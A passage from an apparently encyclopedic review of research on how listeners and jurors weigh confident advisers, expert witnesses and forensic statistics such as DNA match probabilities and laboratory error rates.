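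| Feedback | Movement towards confident advisers | Movement towards hesitant advisers | Effect of the adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 if right, 0.79 if wrong |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant difference |

With free feedback, participants moved their estimates further towards good advice than bad, and the adviser's confidence had no significant effect. Without feedback, they moved about as far towards bad advice as good, and almost all the way to a confident adviser's answer even when it was wrong. They were more cautious when rating him. They rated a confident, accurate adviser at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, but his advice moved their estimates about equally in both cases. A survey that measured only trust would therefore have missed most of his influence.

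When participants could buy feedback, only 44 percent ever did, and they bought it less often to check a confident adviser (0.63 times on average) than a hesitant one (1.58 times). Participants who never bought any moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advice and 0.42 of the way towards hesitant advice. Confidence made no difference to how far buyers moved, but accurate advisers influenced them much more than inaccurate ones. However, participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

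Declining to buy feedback could be sensible. Feedback on a photograph arrived only after the final estimate for it, so it could help only with later photographs and was useless on the fifth. Checking the hesitant adviser first also makes sense if advisers express their confidence honestly. If some are bluffing, a listener has more reason to check the confident adviser, because without a check she will rely more on his advice.

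Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why Price and Stone's students did not turn against the overconfident adviser. The students made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for accuracy, so they may have given the outcomes less attention; feedback can take effort to use even when it is freely available. The advisers' stated confidence also differed by about 15 points instead of 65, and both advisers were right about the same stocks.

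### When a confident mistake was reasonable

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated and extended one of the car accident experiments to see whether people make allowances for a confident witness who is wrong through no fault of his own. Participants read statements from two witnesses who disagreed about which driver was to blame. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which statement to believe, then did both again after each of two new pieces of information.

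One group of 108 people learned that both witnesses had picked the wrong man, and then that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. A second group of 109 learned that both witnesses had picked the right man, and then that neither could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Hesitant witness | Share believing the confident witness |
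|---|---|---|---|
| First group: statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both identifications were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The mistake was reasonable | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Second group: statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both identifications were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither witness saw the face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

Participants rated the confident witness higher when they learned he had been right and lower when they learned he had been wrong, while their ratings of the hesitant witness hardly changed. If the confident witness had a good excuse for his error, he regained most of the credibility he had lost. If he had been right only by a lucky guess, his rating fell by more than it had risen. Participants were therefore judging whether his confidence was justified, as well as whether he was right. Whether his confidence was justified is a better guide to his future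 reliability than a single outcome.

Anyone can understand why an identical twin is a good excuse for mistaking one person for another. But a toxicologist whose arsenic finding fails a later test may blame the way the samples were preserved, and few jurors could tell whether that excuse is good.

### Why advisers overstate their confidence

Some advisers are sincerely overconfident, like the students who were 74 percent sure of their guesses. Others may knowingly exaggerate their confidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers may believe that confidence brings rewards or that admitting uncertainty will hurt them, and that earlier experiments give this belief some support.

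In Sah and colleagues' second experiment, sounding confident when feedback was free raised an accurate adviser's rating from 4.27 to 4.41, a difference small enough to be chance, and lowered an inaccurate adviser's from 2.98 to 2.39. Taking these averages at face value, an adviser who sounds sure gains 0.14 points if she proves right and loses 0.59 if she proves wrong. Exaggerating her confidence would therefore improve her expected rating only if her chance of proving right were above about 81 percent. Without feedback, sounding confident raises her rating whether she is right or wrong.

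In the experiments in Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, people who sold advice were overconfident, and this helped them sell it. They were more overconfident when they competed for customers than when each seller had a customer to himself. Expert witnesses may feel the same pressure to sound certain when they compete for lawyers' business.

An adviser may be able to admit uncertainty without losing much credibility, depending on how she does it. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a Chicago Booth summary of earlier experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, reports that participants preferred advisers with a confident manner but did not rate advice lower for containing a probability or a range of outcomes. In direct comparisons, most chose uncertain advice over certain advice. The exception was a confident-seeming adviser who added "probably". An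 adviser might therefore do well to say firmly that the chance is 70 percent. The same approach could also suit a doctor with an unclear diagnosis or a developer deciding how an AI system should express doubt.

### Expert witnesses who sound too sure

Moderate confidence worked best in a mock-jury experiment. The 299 students in the analysis each watched a film of an expert testifying at a sentencing that the convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. An actor played the expert with low, moderate or high confidence. The unconfident expert had a quivering voice, corrected himself and asked for questions to be repeated. The moderately confident one spoke steadily and said he was "reasonably certain". The highly confident one said he was "certain", spoke loudly and fast, and leaned forward.

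The students rated the moderately confident expert most credible, somewhat ahead of the highly confident one and far ahead of the unconfident one. However, they did not see the highly confident expert as significantly more confident than the moderate one. They liked and trusted the highly confident expert less, perhaps because he seemed pushy. The experiment changed his manner and his stated certainty together, so it can't show which of them lowered his ratings. It also can't measure discrimination, because all three experts made the same prediction and the students couldn't find out whether it was right.

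Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that experts are generally less persuasive when they sound certain. In 2010 Karmarkar and Tormala reported that experts persuade people more when they express some uncertainty, while non-experts persuade more when they sound sure. A replication published in 2024, with 1,018 participants, repeated one of their experiments, which used a restaurant recommendation, and did not find this pattern. Certainty helped slightly overall, and the estimated benefit was no smaller for experts. The average person who read a recommendation expressing certainty was more persuaded than about 57 percent of those who read an uncertain one.

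The effect of confidence may also depend on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to allow for certainty. Averaging over both groups could hide these opposite reactions, which may help explain why the average effect in the restaurant experiment was so small.

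Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several forecasts seemed more expert if their confidence varied. Some could even gain by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. It makes sense for listeners to look for this variation, because an adviser who is 95 percent sure of everything doesn't help them tell his good forecasts from his bad ones. But an adviser can easily vary his stated confidence without knowing which of his forecasts are better.

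People also respond to what others tell them about an adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the adviser's when the description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Advisers described unfavourably therefore still had considerable influence. In Sah and colleagues' experiment without feedback, the gap between confident and hesitant advisers was 33 percentage points, about twice this 16-point range, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

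### Whether listeners can learn who was right

The two hypotheses can both be true if listeners rely on confidence until they learn, with little effort, who was right. Even then, confidence may still sway listeners when advisers compete. According to a press report on Moore's work, reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, buyers of advice began to avoid sellers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident sellers more than outweighed this. Buyers in such a market have to remember several sellers' records, whereas Sah and colleagues' participants had one adviser each.

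Listeners without feedback can also judge an adviser by whether he agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, propose that people give such agreement more weight when they are confident in their own answer. Judging by agreement can work if the listener knows something about the subject. Suppose she answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and her errors are independent of her advisers'. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with her on 66 percent of questions, and one who is right 60 percent of the time will agree on 54 percent. If she is only guessing, both will agree with her half the time, and she won't learn which is better. If an adviser shares her mistakes, he will seem better than he is. People tend to prefer agreeable advisers to accurate ones when they get no feedback, and accurate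 ones when they do, according to *Advice-taking in the Dates task*, an account of a replication.

Asking people who have already heard an adviser may not help either. In research described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), one group rated some advisers too favourably. The researchers passed these ratings on to a second group, hoping to make its expectations more realistic, but the second group became even more optimistic than the first.

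Jurors usually hear an expert in only one case and may never learn whether he was right. A cross-examiner can give them some feedback by catching him in a confident error on a point they can check, such as a date. In the car accident experiments, a confident mistake about a passenger made people less willing to believe the witness about the collision. But a toxicologist's mistake about a date may have little to do with whether his toxicology is sound.

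## Mock-jury experiments with competing expert witnesses

Jurors can notice when an expert gets a date wrong, but flaws in the expert's research are harder to see. Psychologists have run mock trials to find out whether jurors notice such flaws, what they rely on when they don't, and whether an opposing expert or good cross-examination helps.

### How a mock trial works

In a mock-jury experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to versions of a case that differ in only one or two details, such as the expert's credentials, and ask them for a verdict and ratings of the witnesses. If the groups give reliably different answers, the changed details are almost certainly the reason. Researchers can seldom isolate the effect of such details in court records, because a party with a weak expert may also have a weak case in other ways.

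Mock jurors may vote differently because their verdicts have no real consequences. In *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* (2025), an overwhelming majority of participants voted guilty, possibly because they knew nobody would be punished. A readiness to convict has little effect on comparisons between versions of a case if it affects every version equally. But if nearly everyone convicts, verdicts can't show much difference between versions, so researchers also ask for ratings on finer scales.

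### Credentials, fees and technical language

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a civil trial. A worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and two professors disagreed about whether PCBs could have caused it. Depending on the version of the video, the plaintiff's expert had either degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure universities and far fewer articles. He also spoke either plainly or technically, using terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis" and "lymphoid atrophy" in the technical version instead of describing damage to the liver and immune system. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical testimony conveyed the same information. The defence expert always had impressive credentials and spoke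 technically.

| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors finding for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testimony, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical testimony, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain testimony, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain testimony, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Stronger credentials helped the expert when his testimony was technical. When the testimony was in plain language, the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues had predicted the first result from a theory of persuasion in which people examine the content of a message when they are willing and able to, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's status.

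The verdicts are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the groups had only 12 to 16 members. The two percentages for technical testimony correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. If credentials made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18 times in 100, whereas Cooper and colleagues report a probability of 1 in 1,000.

The probability estimates differ more clearly, averaging 49 percent with the weaker credentials and 96 percent with the better ones. That takes the odds from about 1 to 1 to about 23 to 1. Taking the averages at face value, jurors treated the better credentials as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 24. Relying on credentials is reasonable for a juror who can't follow the argument, but these jurors seem to have relied on them too heavily. It is hard to believe that professors with famous degrees are that much more reliable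 than professors at large state universities.

In *Hired Gun Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) ran three more mock trials to see how jurors react to an expert's fee. Vierling reports in *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom* (2003) that jurors in the first experiment sided with the plaintiff in every version except the one in which a highly credentialed expert received a very large fee. They found that expert annoying and did not believe him. In the second, jurors reacted the same way to a highly paid expert who often testified in court. The third varied the difficulty of the testimony, and this "hired gun" effect appeared mainly when it was hard to follow.

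Impressive credentials can therefore help an expert or add to the impression that his opinion was bought. Jurors have good reason to distrust a well-paid, frequent witness if lawyers rehire experts for saying what they want to hear, but less reason if lawyers rehire them for explaining things well. These experiments can't show why lawyers rehire experts. They also can't measure how well jurors tell sound testimony from unsound, because none of them varied whether the testimony was sound.

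### Which flaws in research jurors notice

Margaret Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and their colleagues varied the quality of the expert's research. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) has the clearest comparison of different flaws. 223 jury-eligible Californians read a 16-page summary of a child sexual abuse trial. A psychologist testified for the defence about his research on how suggestive questions affect children's memories. In his study, 200 ten-year-olds had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it.

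In the sound version, an interviewer asked half the children neutral questions and the other half suggestive questions that contained false information. Both sets of questions covered important and minor details equally, and the interviewer did not know what results the psychologist expected. Three other versions each had one flaw:

- The study had no control group, because every child heard suggestive questions. Nobody could then tell how many mistakes the children would have made with neutral ones.
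- The study had a confound, meaning that the two groups differed in a second way. The suggestive questions covered only minor details and the neutral ones only important details, so children in the suggestive group may have made more mistakes because minor details are harder to remember.
- The study risked experimenter bias, because the interviewer knew the expected results and might have steered the children towards them.

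| Version of the study | Jurors who correctly reported the flawed feature | Average rating of the research (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | | 4.85 |
| No control group | 93% | 3.77 |
| Confound | 86% | 4.28 |
| Experimenter bias | 90% | 4.32 |

Jurors rated only the study without a control group reliably lower than the sound one. Nearly all the jurors who read about a confound or a biased interviewer could report the relevant fact afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain their ratings. McAuliff and Duckworth think these flaws take more knowledge of research methods to understand. However, the ratings for the studies with these two flaws fell about half as far as the rating for the study without a control group, and they did not differ reliably from that rating either. Jurors may therefore have had a weak sense that something was wrong, which the experiment was too small to confirm.

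The flaws in the psychologist's study made no reliable difference to verdicts. But a juror could think poorly of the study and still have good reasons to acquit or convict, because the psychologist was one of four witnesses and his research concerned children in general.

Earlier experiments, as McAuliff and Duckworth summarise them, gave similar but less consistent results. In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriella Nunez used a workplace harassment case and a study of sexualised advertising. Jurors again marked down the study when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound or a biased interviewer. In a 2008 experiment with a similar case, only jurors high in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, responded to a missing control group.

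Knowing that a study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal might help jurors who can't assess it themselves, but they do not use this information consistently. In a 1999 experiment by Kovera, McAuliff and a third colleague, jurors thought better of a study and trusted the expert more when the study had been published. The 2008 experiment did not find this. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, publication had no overall effect on ratings of the research. Among jurors who read a version of the study that had no control group, those who learned that a journal had published it thought the defendant more likely to be guilty (6.13 on a seven-point scale, against 4.81), even though the expert was testifying for him. McAuliff and Duckworth doubt that this odd result is robust.

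### Whether an opposing expert helps

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected opposing evidence to expose shaky testimony. In 2008 Lora Levett and Kovera tested this assumption with a transcript of another child abuse trial. The defence expert described research that was either sound or flawed. One group of jurors read no reply from the prosecution, a second read testimony from a standard opposing expert, and a third read testimony from an opposing expert who addressed the defence expert's methods.

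Jurors who read either opposing expert convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. Verdicts did not depend on whether the opposing expert discussed methods. If opposing experts had helped jurors tell sound research from flawed research, they should have damaged the defence more when its research was flawed. Their effect was therefore the same as that of the lecture on junk science on Ben, the imaginary juror who became more sceptical of every claim.

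The ratings of research quality were slightly more encouraging. According to McAuliff and Duckworth, jurors in the 2008 experiment rated the sound study above the one without a control group only when the opposing expert criticised the methods, and even then the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

Some of the jurors' scepticism may have been reasonable. If an unsound study is easier to attack, the prosecution is more likely to find an expert to oppose it. A juror who hears an opposing expert should then trust the defence expert a little less than one who doesn't, even before considering what the opponent says. But the opponent's explanation should also have helped jurors distinguish the flawed study from the sound one, and there was no sign in their verdicts that it did.

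Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reports three further studies, with materials that included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. Levett also tested changes meant to correct for jurors' existing attitudes and for how experts present their credentials, but the results were inconclusive.

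A later experiment seemed to find the opposite. Its 155 participants considered a sexual assault case in which a forensic expert drew invalid conclusions from a comparison of hairs. When a defence expert explained the limits of those conclusions, more participants voted not guilty. But every participant heard invalid testimony, so the result doesn't show whether the defence expert made them better at distinguishing valid from invalid testimony or just more sceptical in general.

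### Cross-examination and deliberation

Lawyers seem to have the same difficulty noticing flaws as jurors, and they can't expose a flaw in cross-examination unless they notice it. McAuliff and Duckworth describe a 2009 experiment in which lawyers read about an expert's study and decided whether to ask the judge to exclude it. A missing control group did not affect their decisions or how reliable they thought the study was, but they thought it was more reliable when other scientists accepted it. In *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments* (2013), Austin asked 95 lawyers to write cross-examination questions, and their questions would not have exposed unreliable research. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, her 2019 journal article found that judges, lawyers and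 jurors were all largely insensitive to the quality of the science.

Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence*, an overview of her research, concludes that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws. But in her article for the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, she acknowledges that cross-examination and opposing experts sometimes help.

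Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested what happens when the cross-examiner does find the flaws. They adapted the PCB trial and divided 192 students into 32 juries of six. Each jury heard one expert describe a strong rat study and the other describe a weak one. The weak study had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in a less realistic way and had not been peer reviewed. The plaintiff's expert had the strong study in half the juries and the defence expert had it in the other half, so a general preference for one side could not explain the results. The experts had similar credentials and fees.

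Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer question the weak expert about the flaws in his study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating.

| What the cross-examination covered | Strong expert, before → after | Weak expert, before → after | Gap, before → after |
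|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 | −0.24 → 0.40 |
| The flaws in the weak study as well | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 | 0.07 → 1.55 |

The gap between the two experts' credibility ratings measures how well jurors distinguished the strong expert from the weak one. Before deliberation, even the students who had heard about the flaws rated the two almost equally. During deliberation, the gap in their juries grew by about 1.5 points. The strong expert gained credibility while the weak one lost it, so the jurors had not simply become more sceptical of both. If the experiment had left out deliberation, researchers might have concluded that the cross-examination did very little.

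The evidence on verdicts is less clear. Salerno and colleagues combined each student's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that the strong study supported. In their statistical model, deliberation improved these scores only when students had heard about the flaws. Without that information, students low in need for cognition tended to become less accurate. Yet average scores rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from 16.28 to 17.51 among students who had heard about the flaws and from 15.27 to 16.52 among those who had not.

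Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the strong study supported. About a fifth had not agreed when their half hour ran out, so roughly as many juries chose the wrong verdict as the right one. This is hard to reconcile with the individual scores, which were far towards the accurate end of the scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a well-aimed cross-examination can change how credible each expert seems than that it leads juries to the right verdict.

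Salerno and colleagues also transcribed the deliberations and classified 1,642 comments about the experts. About 80 percent concerned the content of the testimony, such as the missing control group, and only 14 percent concerned things like credentials and fees. Jurors used an expert's fee as an argument in 31 comments and rejected that argument in 27, often because both experts had been paid.

Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to credentials, fees and similar matters were more likely to reach the right verdict. The two experts were alike in these respects, so such comments could not help anyone work out which study was better. But they seemed to make jurors who already favoured the strong study more persuasive, perhaps because some other jurors couldn't follow the scientific argument or didn't care about it. This pattern appeared only when the cross-examination had covered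 the flaws. The result is also fragile because it rests on 32 juries and is barely statistically significant.

### What real jurors say they do

Interviews with former jurors give a more favourable picture of how jurors evaluate experts than most of the experiments do. In 2003 Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans published an analysis of interviews with 55 jurors from seven civil trials. These jurors described considering both the expert and the content of the testimony, although critics often complain that jurors judge experts by superficial characteristics. Jurors in an earlier study of long civil trials, which Cooper and colleagues cite, said the evidence was difficult but manageable.

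People are not always aware of what persuaded them, and they may give the reasons they think a good juror should have. Salerno and colleagues' transcripts help because they record what mock jurors said while still deciding, and they support Ivković and Hans on what jurors pay attention to. Cooper and colleagues' jurors remembered the testimony fairly well, correctly answering an average of 7.3 out of 10 true-or-false questions.

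But jurors can discuss and remember testimony without judging it well. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, 90 percent of participants who read about the biased interviewer could say that she had known the expected results, but they did not rate the study reliably lower. Interviews can't detect this kind of failure because nobody knows which experts in the seven trials were right. The critics may therefore have good reason to doubt how well jurors evaluate testimony, even if jurors don't ignore its content.

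### Explaining research methods to jurors

An explanation might help jurors who notice a flaw without seeing why it matters. However, in the experiment on hair comparison, a judge's instructions about the invalid testimony did not affect verdicts. McAuliff and Duckworth suggest that laypeople may need more specialised training to recognise confounds and experimenter bias.

Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave participants a short lesson of this kind. Participants read a glossary of research terms and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. They then read several fictional criminal cases. In each, the defence lawyer cited a study of false memories that cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. Participants rated their confidence in the study and the suspect's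 guilt, both out of 100.

Laypeople had more confidence in studies with about 1,000 participants than in studies with about 10. Average confidence rose from 53 to 68 in one group of 89 people and from 54 to 65 in another group of 91. But the second group had no more confidence in a replication (a repeat of an earlier study) or a meta-analysis (a combination of many studies) than in a single original study. People with doctorates did rate replications and meta-analyses higher. All of them had read the same glossary, so apparently laypeople can know what a replication is without treating it as stronger evidence.

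Neither laypeople nor people with doctorates reliably trusted a study more when its researchers had preregistered it, that is, recorded their plans in advance. This may not be a mistake. Wiechert and colleagues note that preregistered psychology studies have not always been easier to replicate than others, and a vague plan offers little protection against bias.

None of these features reliably changed participants' judgments of the suspect's guilt, even among people with doctorates. Whether a study had 10 or 1,000 participants had a large effect on confidence in the research but no clear effect on judgments of guilt. One possible reason is that a study can show that suggestive questions can distort memory without showing that they distorted a particular witness's memory. Participants may also have given the research little weight from the start. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations,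 because everyone who read a case also read a study that favoured the suspect.

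## Experiments on statistical testimony

Forensic evidence sometimes comes with a number that researchers can use to calculate how far it should change a juror's mind. When a DNA analyst reports that a defendant's profile matches a trace from a crime scene, she usually adds the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would also match. Researchers can then compare what jurors should conclude from that number with what they do conclude. The calculation is harder when a juror hears about a study of children's memory and has to apply it to one witness.

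### What a match is worth

Suppose a laboratory reports that a defendant's DNA matches a trace, and the random match probability is 1 in a million. The laboratory never misses a true match, but it wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between different people's samples. Based on the other evidence, 10,000 people, including the defendant, are equally likely to have left the trace.

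If the laboratory tested all 10,000 people, it would report a match for the person who left the trace and, by mistake, for about ten others. It would probably find nobody who matched by coincidence. The defendant is one of about 11 people with a reported match, so the chance that he left the trace is about 9 percent. A juror who forgot about laboratory error would put that chance at about 99 percent.

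Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The prior odds that the defendant left the trace are 1 to 9,999. If he did not leave it, the chance of a reported match is about 1 in 1,000 plus 1 in a million, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 999.

| What the juror considers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the defendant left the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence only | 1,000,000 | 99% |
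| Coincidence and laboratory error | about 999 | 9% |
| The same, after a second laboratory independently reports a match | about 500,000 | 98% |

Once the juror allows for laboratory error, a rarer profile hardly strengthens the evidence. If the random match probability were 1 in a billion, the answer would still be 9 percent. A test by a second laboratory helps much more, because two laboratories that err independently will both make a false report only once in a million cases.

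A second test would not help if somebody had contaminated the sample. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) recounts the case of Adam Scott, who spent five months in custody in 2011 on a charge of raping a woman in Manchester. His phone records placed him more than 300 kilometres away, but his DNA matched the sample from the victim. Laboratory staff had contaminated the sample with DNA that Scott had given in an unrelated matter.

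### Two ways to misread the number

In 1987 William Thompson and Edward Schumann described two opposite errors that people make with match evidence. People who commit the prosecutor's fallacy mistake the random match probability, which is the chance that an innocent person would match, for the chance that a defendant who matches is innocent. In the example, a juror who made this mistake would think there was one chance in a million that somebody else left the trace, when there are about ten chances in 11. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, illustrate the mistake more simply by noting that every monkey has two arms and two legs, but not everyone with two arms and two legs is a monkey.

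The defence attorney's fallacy dismisses a match because other people would match too. A lawyer might point out that a profile shared by one person in a million belongs to more than 300 Americans, and conclude that the match is almost no evidence against his client. But few if any of those 300 are among the 10,000 people who could have left the trace. Even allowing for the laboratory's error rate, the match raised the chance that the defendant left the trace from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11. Both fallacies leave out the other evidence in the case.

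Specialists make these errors too. Aitken and Taroni cite a 2007 inquiry by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which found that an accredited forensic laboratory was routinely committing the prosecutor's fallacy in its reports for criminal trials. Cuellar (2025) writes in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* that forensic examiners and lawyers still need to learn how to avoid the fallacy.

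The same confusion can arise without any match. At Sally Clark's trial in England for murdering her two infant sons, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two sudden infant deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. That figure is the square of 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death. Squaring is valid only if the two deaths are independent, but a shared genetic or household cause would make a second death more likely after a first.

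Even a correct figure would not have given the chance that Clark was innocent. The jury needed to compare two unlikely explanations, because mothers also very rarely murder two infants. Aitken and Taroni calculate that an infant in England and Wales was 17 to 25 times more likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome than by homicide, though nobody had good figures for two deaths in a family like Clark's. The Court of Appeal first dismissed the statistics as of "minimal significance". In 2003 it quashed the convictions, mainly because of new medical evidence, but it also suspected that Meadow's figure might have had a major effect on the jury.

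### How jurors weigh a match

*Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reports an unusually realistic experiment. At a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, 480 people who had answered a jury summons watched a 70-minute film of a bank robbery trial and deliberated in 60 juries of eight. The robber had dropped a sweatshirt with two hairs in its hood. An FBI analyst testified that the hairs matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child and is less distinctive than the DNA in a cell's nucleus. He said only 1 white man in 5,072 would match.

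A geneticist for the defence pointed out that the FBI could not rule out people whose DNA differed at a single position, because one person can carry both versions. Counting these near matches, she put the figure at 10 in 5,072. By her figure, about 57 white men in the area could have been the source, compared with about six by the FBI's.

About two thirds of the jurors correctly agreed that the near matches mattered, even though the prosecutor had told them otherwise. But 40 percent also agreed that the DNA evidence was worthless because other men could have left the hairs.

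The prosecutor's fallacy was harder to measure. Kaye and colleagues asked jurors whether the DNA evidence excluded at least 99 percent of the population, and whether it showed about a 1 percent chance that someone else was the robber. Of those who accepted the first statement, 55 percent also accepted the second, but so did 39 percent of those who did not accept the first, so jurors could evidently reach the 1 percent figure in other ways. Subtracting 39 from 55 gives a rough estimate that 16 percent committed the fallacy.

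This doesn't show that the defence attorney's fallacy comes more naturally, because the defence lawyer in the film argued it outright, while the prosecutor and his expert avoided the prosecutor's fallacy. Some jurors also correctly rebutted the defence lawyer's argument during deliberation. One remarked that the 57 men would not all be six feet tall with a scar on the face. If one local man in 20 fitted the robber's description, only about three of the 57 would remain.

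Every jury saw the same match, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would have given a weaker match less weight. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) varied the strength of the evidence. Its 541 American participants, recruited online, read about a man accused of a sexual assault. The victim could not identify him, and he had a believable alibi. Participants first judged the case assuming that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and 3.6 percent voted guilty. They then judged it again as if the test had linked him to either DNA on a tap or a shoeprint on the bathroom floor. The random match probability was either 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, although some participants read the same strength of evidence in other terms.

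The DNA match raised the conviction rate to 24 percent, and the shoeprint match raised it to 10 percent. Some participants also estimated the chance of guilt on a scale where each step changed the odds about tenfold. On average, they moved one step for the weaker matches and only two for the stronger ones, which were 10,000 times rarer. These shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of about 10 and 100.

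This may be partly sensible, even though it looks like a failure to understand large numbers. A juror who believed that the laboratory reported a false match once in 1,000 comparisons should use a likelihood ratio of about 91 for the weaker match and 999 for the stronger one, which is only 11 times as large. By this standard, participants responded about correctly to the difference between the matches but gave both too little weight.

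### Why studies disagree about undervaluing

Most experiments have found that people give match evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires. In Nance and Morris (2005), *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, members of an Illinois jury pool considered a DNA match with a random match probability of 1 in 40,000. The weight they gave the match can be measured by the effective likelihood ratio, which is their odds after hearing the evidence divided by their odds before. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 papers, reports that the median effective ratio was only 7 when the expert had expressed the match as a likelihood ratio of 40,000. Participants undervalued the match less when it was presented in other ways.

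In a 2013 experiment by Thompson and two colleagues, people from a county jury pool gave DNA evidence about the right weight, but gave it too much when the risk of laboratory error was high. The random match probability was 1 in a trillion.

The findings disagree partly because researchers use different standards for the right answer. Suppose a juror in the worked example moves from 1 chance in 10,000 to even odds. She has treated the match as having a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. A researcher who considers only the chance of a coincidental match will say the ratio should have been 1,000,000, so she undervalued the match, while one who also includes laboratory error will say it should have been 999, so she overvalued it.

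The answer scale also affects the effective ratio. If people must answer in whole percentages between 1 and 99, the largest possible effective ratio is 9,801, so they can't give full weight to a match with a likelihood ratio of a million. Typing odds removes this ceiling, but few people seem willing to type large numbers. Thompson and Newman asked other participants for odds and found a median effective ratio of 1.5, far below the ratios they found with the stepped scale. Morrison and colleagues doubt that the stepped scale reveals better understanding, because people may pick a position on the list without considering the number beside it.

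People also bring beliefs about the type of evidence to their judgments. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence were to incriminate an innocent person, then calculated how much each participant should have changed their mind given those estimates. On the stepped scale, participants gave DNA about the weight their estimates implied but underweighted shoeprints by about a step and a half, a factor of roughly 30.

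Participants thought laboratory error was less likely when the match was rarer, even though the expert had told them that his figure covered only the chance of a coincidental match. A rare profile doesn't make a technician less likely to mix up two tubes. If jurors in a real trial trust the laboratory more because the match is rare, they could give DNA evidence too much weight even while reasoning consistently from their own estimates.

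In most of these experiments, participants also judged guilt rather than who left the trace. A juror may accept that the defendant's DNA was on the tap and still doubt that he committed the assault. She would then be right to change her estimate of guilt by less than the match probability seems to require.

### Telling jurors how often examiners are wrong

Nance and Morris found that telling jurors about a comparatively high laboratory error rate either had no detectable effect or made them more willing to convict. Some groups heard that the laboratory reported a false match once in 1,000 tests. Combined with a random match probability of 1 in 40,000, this error rate lowers the correct likelihood ratio from 40,000 to about 980, so it should have made jurors less willing to convict.

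The figure may have reassured them because they had expected laboratories to make even more mistakes. Some earlier research found that students thought false DNA matches were common, but most people in Koehler's survey thought such errors were extremely rare.

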